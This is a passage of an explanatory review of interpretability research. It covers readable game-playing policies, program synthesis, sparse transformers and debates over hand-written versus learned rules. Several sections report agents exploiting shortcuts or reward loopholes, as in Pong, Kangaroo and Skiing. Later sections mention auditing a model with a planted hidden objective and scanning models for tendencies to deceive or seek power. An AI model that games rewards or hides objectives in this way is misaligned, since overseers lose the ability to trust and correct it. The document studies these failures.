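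Importance maps, a form of saliency map, had not revealed this problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player who aims the ball past an opponent. Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that such maps are faithful. The evidence also fits a milder conclusion, that the maps marked the opponent's paddle as important but couldn't show whether the agent was using it to aim or as a substitute for the ball.

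An engineer could have found the shortcut without the tree, by hiding the opponent. But Delfosse and colleagues report that nobody had noticed the problem in about a decade of training agents on Pong. Reading the tree gave them a reason to try hiding the opponent.

### Removing the opponent from the list

To repair the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agents again. Their average score on normal Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, and they could now play when the opponent was invisible. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. The new policy never received the opponent's position, so it could not depend on it, which is a much stronger guarantee than a successful test would give.

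Deleting concepts was less successful in other games. Delfosse and colleagues removed the concepts they judged unimportant for each of nine games, and in Boxing the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. Each agent had only three training runs, but a drop that large suggests that at least one deleted concept was useful.

They also used the named concepts to write extra rewards. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. An extra reward for moving towards the baby led the agents to complete the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two flags of the next gate. This reward was readable, but they hadn't foreseen that the agent would learn to stop between the flags. Adding a reward for speed fixed this.

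### Hiding the background instead

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, including Delfosse (2025), argued that people can correct a fault like the one in Pong without giving the agent a symbolic description that names every object. The repair in Pong had seemed to show that such a description was necessary. Their method, OCCAM, finds the objects on the screen, blanks out everything else and gives the resulting picture to an ordinary convolutional network. In the simplest version, the program that finds the objects doesn't need to identify them.

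Agents were trained on normal Pong with several kinds of input, then tested against an opponent that stops moving once it has returned the ball and against an invisible one.

| Input | Normal opponent | Opponent that stops | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen images | 21 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| Objects without the background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plain white boxes for the objects | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
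| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of positions and properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

The list of positions, the most readable input, gave the worst results. Blüml and colleagues attribute the success of the masked pictures to convolution, which links things that are close together. The ball bounces off the player's own paddle, so a network that favours nearby objects is more likely to rely on the ball than on the paddle on the far side. A network that reads a list of numbers has no such built-in preference for nearby objects.

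This is good evidence that a shortcut can be reduced without a full symbolic description. But masking is a weaker repair than deleting the opponent, because the masked pictures still contained it and an agent could still have learned to follow it. Some results with an opponent that stops were very uneven, ranging from −2 to 20 for the white boxes. An engineer would also have to run these tests to find out which cue an agent had learned, because there is no tree to read.

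Blüml and colleagues say that the effect was inconsistent in other games. In Riverraid, agents given masked pictures scored about the same on the normal game as agents given ordinary ones. In a variant with a differently shaped river, the agents with ordinary pictures scored 6,689 points and those with masked pictures scored fewer than 3,000, perhaps because the masks hid the river.

### Editing a policy by hand

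Delfosse and colleagues still had to retrain their agents after deleting the opponent. With INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues repaired the same fault by editing the program. In one of its six tests, they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height. The edited program played normal Pong as well as before and no longer failed against an opponent that stops moving.

Their repair in Seaquest was also a single line. Players are supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies, so the agents rarely brought any divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added an instruction at the top of the program to go up whenever a condition about a diver was true. The agent then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6%. Because the new line comes first, it overrides everything below it, including any rule for avoiding enemies. A reader can see this side effect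 in the program, but would have to play the game to find out how much it matters.

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, and the practitioners found INTERPRETER's the easiest to understand and trust. Ratings are weaker evidence than correct predictions, since people can feel they understand a policy and still be wrong about what it will do.

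A test with people who knew only basic programming comes closer to measuring repair. It used LEAPS, a method that Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. LEAPS writes programs with loops for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It first trains a network to convert random programs into lists of numbers and back, so that similar lists give programs that behave similarly. It then searches for a list whose program earns a high reward, without having to imitate another policy.

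The participants received three programs that worked imperfectly and could change up to three or five statements in each. A perfect score was 1.

| Task | Original | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a marker wherever there is one already | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These few small changes produced large improvements, and nobody could make comparable edits to the weights of a network. However, the interface showed an animation of each edited program and its new reward, so participants could make progress by trial and error. The paper's acknowledgements list only three participants, and the study had no comparison group of people who saw the rewards but could not understand the program.

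Some of LEAPS's programs are also harder to understand than they look. One that climbs a staircase begins with a loop in which the robot turns right and moves forward until it finds a marker. On an open floor, four rounds of this loop would bring the robot back to where it started. The robot climbs only because the walls block some of its moves. Every instruction is in plain English, but a reader has to trace the robot's path on a particular staircase to see why the program works.

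### A readable scheduler

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies the idea to deciding the order in which a factory's machines should process a set of jobs. Its system, ProRL, produces programs that choose between five rules factories already use, such as taking the job with the most work remaining. The programs choose using five measurements, such as the proportion of machines that are free. ProRL makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each version and keeps the version that finishes the jobs soonest.

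One program starts by calculating

1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST

where AM is the proportion of free machines, AO is the proportion of available operations, and the other three measure how evenly the work is balanced. If the result is positive, the program takes the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it calculates a second sum to choose between two other rules. If all five measurements are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, which is positive. If ST then rises to 0.7, the first sum becomes −0.133, and the second sum selects the job with the fewest operations remaining.

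A factory manager could check this arithmetic but might still wonder why a small rise in ST should almost reverse the priorities. Hu and colleagues limited the depth of their programs because large ones are hard to understand. They also had a language model write explanations, which would need checking like any other interpretation.

ProRL produced better schedules than any single rule did, and better ones than a network trained to choose between the same rules. Some networks that build whole schedules did better than ProRL. One that generates and improves many candidate schedules came closer than ProRL to the best known results on 12 of 16 groups of problems, while ProRL was ahead on the other four, which were among the larger ones. Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, so these results don't show how well one program would handle a new set of jobs.

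### Whether programs generalise better

Verma et al. and Trivedi et al. both concluded that programs handle new situations better than networks do, but their comparisons changed several things at once.

In TORCS, the programs drove more slowly than the networks, by 13% on one training track and 45% on the other, and steered much more gently. A slow car is easier to keep on an unfamiliar track, so some of the programs' advantage there may have come from cautious driving. The network received all 29 sensors, while the acceleration program used only two, so the program had fewer chances to depend on peculiarities of the training track. People had also supplied the PID controllers, a design engineers already knew to be reliable.

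The Karel results are just as hard to interpret. Trivedi and colleagues tested programs learned on small stair-climbing and maze grids on grids of 100 by 100. The programs scored a perfect 1.00 on both tasks, and every alternative scored 0.10 or less. One alternative, a network that took the whole grid as input, could not accept a larger grid, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch. Its scores therefore measure learning on a large grid, not generalisation from a small one. Another network received the same simple observations as the programs, but it had scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so its failure on the large one is weak evidence of poor generalisation. The maze is better evidence, because the same network scored 1.00 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one.

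VIPER's decision trees are also readable, but they fell from 0.69 to 0.10 in the maze, so LEAPS's advantage probably came from its loops. An instruction to keep going until the robot finds the marker works on a grid of any size, and VIPER's trees cannot express it. A readable form was not enough in Pong either, where the original SCoBots failed as badly as the networks when the opponent disappeared.

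In a 2025 position paper, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Lelis and colleagues revisited four earlier studies and found that networks could generalise as well as the programs after simple changes to how they were trained. These included using a simpler network, giving it the same few inputs as the program, and changing the reward to favour safer behaviour, such as driving slowly. They still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that the usual tests leave out, such as those that need a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out.

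Limiting a policy's inputs and adding the right structure can improve generalisation whether or not the resulting policy is readable. If the policy is readable, some of its failures are also easier to find and repair.

### Concepts that people have to supply

All these programs and trees work with quantities that people chose in advance. If a list of concepts leaves out something important, training cannot add it. Kohler and colleagues give the example of Seaquest's oxygen gauge. If the gauge isn't on the list, the agent cannot learn to surface when oxygen runs low. Similarly, many object detectors treat the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze as background, although a player needs them to find a route.

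A person or another program also has to measure these quantities. Delfosse and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using software that reads object positions from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory and would normally need a neural network to detect objects. The robot could then fail even with a flawless tree because the detector mistook a shadow for a hole.

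Delfosse and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect detection by hiding objects 5% of the time and adding random errors of a few pixels to their positions. Performance dropped noticeably in only one of the nine games, Kangaroo. This result is encouraging, but they tested agents that still used a network to choose actions, not the final trees. Random errors are also easier to cope with than systematic ones, such as a detector that never recognises a certain kind of object.

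Longer lists of concepts create their own problems. Seaquest has 172 features, and the computer ran out of memory when INTERPRETER was allowed to compare every pair. Kohler and colleagues had to remove features that never changed, which left 54. This works only if the removed features also stay constant when the program is used. A ladder that never moves in training could move later, and the program would have no way to respond.

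### Language models with few connections

Nobody could list in advance all the concepts a language model needs. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI in November 2025, describes a different way to make a model easier to read. The researchers kept most of the model's weights at zero throughout training, so each unit had only a few connections. Training still determined what the units represented.

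They then chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were often small enough to follow by hand, and many of their units corresponded to recognisable ideas. Unlike training a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model, this method shows the model's own connections rather than an approximation of them.

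For a model of a given size, fewer connections made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number for a language model. Sparsely connected models also need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. The researchers already knew what a correct answer looked like for each task, so the results show that some small circuits are readable, but not whether the same method would expose a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

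## The argument that designed systems are more transparent

Gao and colleagues' sparse language models became easier to read but less capable. Some people conclude that where a mistake would be costly, it is safer to avoid learned rules and write the rules by hand. Their argument has three premises:

1. People can read a rule that people wrote.
2. If people can read a rule, they can check and repair it.
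3. People cannot read a rule that a system learned.

So where failure is costly, people should prefer designed rules.

The argument is incomplete because its premises imply that people can check and repair designed rules, but not that they can't check and repair learned ones. Developers greatly reduced the CoinRun agents' main fault by moving the coin in some training levels, without reading any weights. A defender could reply that reading the rules makes checking and repair more reliable, which is plausible because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. But the conclusion then depends on how much reliability reading adds and how much performance people give up for it.

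### Mortgages, pacemakers and parole

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank hides each applicant's race from the program, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. Given ten applications from equally qualified people, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. It may be nearly impossible to find out why if the program is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it penalises people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

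The example is a good reason to want a system that people can inspect, but both programs in it learned their rules from data. It therefore supports choosing readable rules, whether people write them or a program learns them.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closer to defending hand-written rules. Muehlhauser summarises what he calls a common view, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but engineers have more methods available if they can see how it works. In a logic-based system, people usually write the statements by hand, and the logic gives each statement one precise meaning. Engineers can check the statements for contradictions and can sometimes use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. Such proofs can uncover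 faults that occur only in rare combinations of conditions. Engineers have applied them to at least parts of flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common alternative of using an unreadable model and building a second one to explain it. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead. Even where the two agree, they may use different features. For example, suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin studied, so a second model could make nearly the same predictions using race. A judge who relied on the second model would wrongly conclude that the first one uses race.

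Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and the company that sells it keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a rule that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The CORELS rule predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
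- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, both systems had similar rates of each kind of error.

CORELS keeps its rules short by looking for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 10 predictions.

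The example counts against the three-premise argument. Outsiders cannot read COMPAS, even though experts designed it. Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The CORELS rule came from a learning algorithm, and anyone can read it in a few seconds, so the premise that people cannot read learned rules is false in general. A defender could still apply the premise to large neural networks that nobody has constrained to be readable, but would then have to compare those networks with readable learned models as well as with hand-written rules.

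### What counts as reading a rule

Whether people can read human-written rules depends on whether "read" means understanding the whole model or understanding its parts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes this distinction, and Glanois and colleagues make the same one between simulatable and decomposable models.

A decision tree may be simulatable one decision at a time but not as a whole. In a full tree with 15 levels of questions, a person can follow any decision by answering 15 questions, but the tree has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, end points, too many for anyone to keep in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares several types of readable model, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason. The same problem leads Lipton to deny that decision trees, linear models or systems of rules are inherently readable. Blob-PROST is an extreme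 case of the problem, with 114,702,400 features that can each be explained individually.

Muehlhauser raises the same problem of size among his doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but this is less obvious when there are 100,000 of each. An engineer can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a particular statement, which may not be possible with the logical system. He also asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it.

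Understanding a model's parts can be misleading too. Lipton points out that a linear model's weight for flu vaccination might be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. For example, suppose unvaccinated old people have a 30% risk of flu and unvaccinated young people a 10% risk, and vaccination lowers either risk by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 old people are vaccinated, compared with 20 out of 100 young people. On average, vaccinated people then have a 21% risk of flu and unvaccinated people a 14% risk, so a linear model that predicts risk from vaccination alone would give vaccination a positive weight. If the model also included age, the weight would be negative.

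| Group | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 25% | 30% |
| Young | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 21% | 14% |

A model that includes age will give vaccination a weight of −5 points, while one that leaves age out will give it +7. Both weights are easy to read, but someone who interpreted the second as the vaccine's effect would think that the vaccine caused flu.

Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed features to perform as well as deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. A linear model's calculations may then be easier to follow than a deep network's, but its inputs may be harder to understand.

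Even someone who understands every part of a program may be unable to predict what it will do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have listed a good move for every position, and if they had tried, the program would have played no better than they did. They expected its moves to lead towards winning positions but gave up the ability to predict particular moves.

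### XCON's 6,200 rules

The history of XCON shows what can happen when a hand-written system grows. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON to configure the computers it sold. Each rule had a condition and an action, so an engineer could read it on its own. In 1980, an early version had 772 rules.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC was finding it harder and harder to change.

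A made-up example shows how clear rules can combine badly. Suppose a cabinet has one free slot, and the system has these two rules:

- If the order includes a disk and a slot is free, install a disk controller.
- If the cabinet has no power supply and a slot is free, install a power supply.

Both rules are sensible, but if the disk rule runs first, the cabinet ends up without power. An engineer who read only one of them would not notice the problem. There are about 298,000 pairs among 772 rules and about 19.2 million among 6,200. Most pairs will never affect each other, but anyone who edits a rule has to know which ones do.

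Another difficulty with large systems of this kind, according to Yen, Juang and MacGregor in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, is that developers usually don't specify clearly what each rule is for. A maintainer can read a rule's condition and action but may not know why the rule is there, and so cannot tell whether it is safe to change.

Wright (1993) describes keeping XCON's rules up to date, consistent and valid as the most serious drawback to emerge after DEC put the system into use. One reason he gives for the constant editing is that, by DEC's estimate, 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year. A learned system would have had to keep up with the same changes, and its developers would have needed new training data each time. XCON's problems are therefore not evidence that a learned system would have been easier to maintain.

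DEC kept using hand-written rules. It developed a new language for them, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. XCON is strong evidence against assuming that people will understand a system because people wrote it, but DEC evidently thought that better organisation could make the rules manageable.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

The premise that readable rules can be checked and repaired also depends on which part of a system people can read. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency:

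- functional transparency, or knowing which algorithm a program follows
- structural transparency, or knowing how the code carries out that algorithm
- run transparency, or knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data

She argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. For example, suppose a designer tells a robot to stop if the nearest hole is less than 1 metre away. The robot could still fall into a hole for several reasons.

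| What the engineer needs to know | Fault that this could reveal |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | At full speed, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop |
| The code | The sensor reports centimetres, so the program treats 50 centimetres as 50 metres |
| The run | Dirt on the sensor made a nearby hole seem far away |

Someone who read only the designer's instruction could work out that the stopping distance was too short, but could not discover the wrong units or the dirty sensor.

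Creel gives real examples of each gap. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Knowing the algorithm had not been enough to expose these errors. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can change the data stored in the electronics, and reading the program would not show which data had changed.

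People can also write a program and lose track of its algorithm. Climate models combine many smaller models, such as those of clouds, oceans and ice, and programmers add local fixes to make them work together. Creel uses the programmers' word "kludge" for a fix that works but has no theoretical justification. After enough kludges, scientists may no longer be able to say what algorithm the whole model follows.

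An engineer can inspect the code of a small neural network and trace its response to a picture through every unit, but may still not know why the network classified the picture correctly or how much each unit contributed.

Two faults from simpler systems fit Creel's account. In the binary search routine, programmers understood the algorithm, and the error came from how the computer stored numbers. In Baird's counterexample, the features were readable, but the value estimates diverged because training visited the states in the wrong proportions.

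People can also make mistakes when entering data, and a short rule reduces this risk because it needs fewer inputs. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in calculating COMPAS scores. If a clerk enters 130 factors and gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the three facts that the CORELS rule uses, the chance is about 3%.

Formal verification can close some of the gap between an algorithm and its code. However, Muehlhauser quotes John Fox, who worked on the safety of AI systems, warning that a proof is only as good as the designers' ability to foresee the conditions of use. Proofs are also expensive. Engineers on the CICS software project, often cited as a major use of formal methods, applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

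Reading a system's rules can still show that it ignores something important, which tests may miss. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission at once if they could read the calculation. Reading a decision tree also exposed the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. So the premise is reasonable if it means that reading a rule makes some faults easier to find and repair, but false if it means that reading the rule is enough.

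### Whether readable models are less accurate

Preferring readable systems in high-stakes settings could do more harm than good if they make more mistakes than unreadable ones. On the common view that Muehlhauser describes, transparency and performance are often in tension, because many of the most powerful methods in AI are among the least transparent.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offences. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data if it is properly prepared. In a 2018 competition to predict who would fail to repay credit, the organisers asked for an unreadable model with an explanation. The readable models were just as accurate, and one won a prize.

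She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team could interpret the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and correcting these led to much larger gains. An experiment that compares algorithms on fixed data would not measure this benefit.

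Rudin argues that accurate, readable models may exist for many tasks because a limited set of data usually permits many models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. She calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and its members make different predictions, it probably includes some simple models. She presents this as a theory, citing as evidence that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

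Even if the theory is right, finding the simple model can be hard. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, but it needed special theorems and software to avoid checking every possible list of rules. Models in a Rashomon set may also behave differently on new kinds of data. In the stars and moons example, a search for the simplest accurate model could choose a rule based on the shortcut, position, but a person who read the rule might notice.

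Pictures are a harder test of Rudin's argument because a single pixel means very little. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training pictures. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. However, training also determines how these networks measure similarity, so a reader can see that the network matched one throat with another, but not necessarily why.

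Lipton is more willing to give up transparency. He warns that some arguments against unreadable systems would rule out any system that could match people on complex tasks. For example, transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but delay improvements in health care.

### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

A learned evaluation may outperform a hand-written one even when the data are highly structured and have meaningful features, as chess positions do. For years, the chess program Stockfish scored positions using a formula whose terms people had written. In September 2020, its developers released Stockfish 12, which added a neural network to do most of this work. They reported that it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost. In each pair, the programs played the same opening twice, each playing White once.

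The developers kept the old formula for some positions in which one side was far ahead, because it was faster to calculate. They removed it in July 2023, and the first official release without it followed in February 2024. They estimated that by then the formula added only about 2 Elo points to the program's strength. A 2-point lead raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. The developers did not think this gain justified maintaining so much code.

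Stockfish is a clear case of a learned rule doing better than a carefully developed hand-written one. It contradicts any claim that readable rules always perform as well on structured data, although Rudin claims only that accuracy and readability need not conflict. The comparison covered only one hand-written formula and one kind of network, so a learned but readable formula might have done better than the hand-written one. Stockfish also remains partly designed, because people wrote the search that decides which positions to evaluate.

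Losing a chess game harms no one, so Stockfish's developers had little reason to sacrifice strength for readability. Its old hand-written evaluation formula has still helped researchers interpret AlphaZero, since it supplied many of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues looked for in that system.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and simple tasks

Sutton used chess as an example in "The Bitter Lesson", before Stockfish adopted its network. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems and made progress for a while, only to fall behind people who applied more computing power to two general methods, search and learning. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 depended on searching an enormous number of positions.

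Sutton argued that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down. He thought researchers should stop looking for simple ways to build in ideas about space, objects or other agents, and instead develop methods that can discover such complexity for themselves. If he is right, people who prefer designed rules for the most difficult tasks, such as driving through a city, may have no adequate rules to choose.

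One reply is that a task may be simple enough to write rules for even if a mind is not. A designer can stop values spreading across a wall by cutting three tiles, without knowing how people think about walls. Verma and colleagues' program for accelerating a simulated racing car needed only two sensors, although it was slower than the network.

The Broward County rule is a less convincing example of a simple task. Human lives are complicated, and the three-part rule may match COMPAS because the available records don't contain enough information for any model to do much better. There is still good reason to use the short rule, since COMPAS gains nothing from its extra factors.

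Sutton was also writing about which methods produce the most capable systems in the long run. Someone could accept his account of that history and still prefer a weaker system for a particular job because its failures are easier to find. The loss in capability depends on the task, and the examples range from no measurable loss in predicting loan repayments to a very large one in chess.

Rudin proposes two policies that would require organisations to compare unreadable models with readable ones. The stricter one would ban an unreadable model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would let organisations introduce an unreadable model but require them to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Under either policy, organisations would test the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability case by case. But if they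 measured accuracy only on data like the training data, a model that relied on a shortcut could still score highest.

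## The argument that learned systems can be made transparent enough

Rudin's policies would make organisations compare an unreadable model with a readable one, but nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation as well as a large language model. For tasks like this, people who want transparency have to look for it in the learned system. The argument that they can find enough of it has four premises:

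1. People can observe and alter every weight and activation in a neural network.
2. Networks represent much of what they compute in terms that people can understand.
3. Methods for reading networks can cover enough of the computation to find dangerous errors.
4. These methods find errors that behavioural tests miss.

So people can make learned systems transparent enough to use, even where failure is costly.

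Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends nearly all of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), although he presents adequate coverage as a goal researchers have not yet reached. Most of his critics accept that people can access the numbers inside a network, but dispute how much of the network people can understand and whether understanding it makes anyone safer.

### Access and understanding

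Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended the claim about access in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, calling neural networks "white boxes" in comparison with brains. Scientists can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living brain, whereas a developer can easily read and change every number in a network. Gradient descent, which depends on this access, lets developers correct a network in a way that parents cannot correct a child.

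The usual reply is that having access to a network's internals is not the same as understanding them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms from a network's weights and activations. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing this work at Google DeepMind, responding to a claim that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. He said that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false".

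Méloux and colleagues could see every weight in their tiny networks and still found tens of thousands of explanations that fitted one of them.

However, Belrose and Pope argue that people can control networks, and control doesn't always require understanding. Developers greatly reduced the CoinRun agents' main fault by retraining them, without knowing which weights had caused it. Access to a network's weights therefore helps people repair it even when nobody understands it. Access helps less with checking the network, because an inspector has to know what a dangerous pattern of numbers would look like.

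Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies often keep private for their most powerful models. In the auditing exercise with a planted objective, the team that failed did not have the weights and training data.

### How much of a network people can name

The evidence that networks use recognisable concepts is fairly strong. Amodei describes an image classifier with a unit that detects cars by the wheels underneath them. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find more abstract features in language models, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

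Circuit tracing has also shown how some features combine. In one example, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps the model name the state's capital, Austin.

It is much less certain how much of a model such features cover. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet contains a billion, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them, though this is only a rough guide because Amodei doesn't explain his estimate. He also expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a few by hand.

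A convincing account of a mechanism may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of mathematical rule for combining two elements into a third. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader one. These networks did a single, precisely defined task, so researchers should expect at least as much difficulty explaining a language model.

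### Amodei's race

Amodei hopes that researchers will develop an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment.

In April 2025, he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, such systems could exist for three to nine years before anyone could scan them reliably.

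Anthropic's stated goal was more ambitious. It wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal fits more easily with Amodei's bet if detecting most problems is a lower standard than a full scan. He wanted companies to invest more in interpretability and governments to make them disclose how they use it to test models. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had a commercial interest, because it hoped to sell models to industries that value explanations.

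### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse language models, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should aim to fully understand how neural networks work.

He compares this with using a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and inspect what it is doing. Without one, a programmer may add instructions that print a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead. Behavioural tests of a model have the same weakness, particularly when two explanations predict the same behaviour. A debugger can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

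Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models, which may be very different from present ones. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working.

Gao offers some evidence of progress. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, which makes over 1,500 in total, and the study did not cover the feed-forward layers. In OpenAI's sparse models, half a dozen channels and units were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

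Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test of whether a circuit is enough to do a task. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average and checked whether the model could still do the task. Earlier researchers had averaged over examples of the task alone, which can preserve useful information. For example, if every example contains two names, the average activations may still indicate that names are present. Gao's team averaged over the full range of the model's training text instead.

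Even this test is far from the standard Gao wants. He reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. His next target is a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and warns of a long path to understanding the company's most powerful models. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible".

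One reader of Gao's post thought its aim was unattainable because a large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. Even if Gao asked only that a person could answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, some answers would still require all that detail. To be certain that the model never lies about its test results, for example, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change the answer. The reader added that if the aim is only to have better evidence than other methods provide, it hardly differs from the less ambitious approach.

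### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose that less ambitious approach, moving "from ambitious reverse-engineering to a focus on pragmatic interpretability" (Nanda et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda had once hoped for much more, but Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised his view as that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

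The team now picks a specific safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for it. It also practises what Nanda and colleagues call "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying complicated ones only if those fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as "really simple, really boring" but effective, and said he wanted a portfolio of different safeguards.

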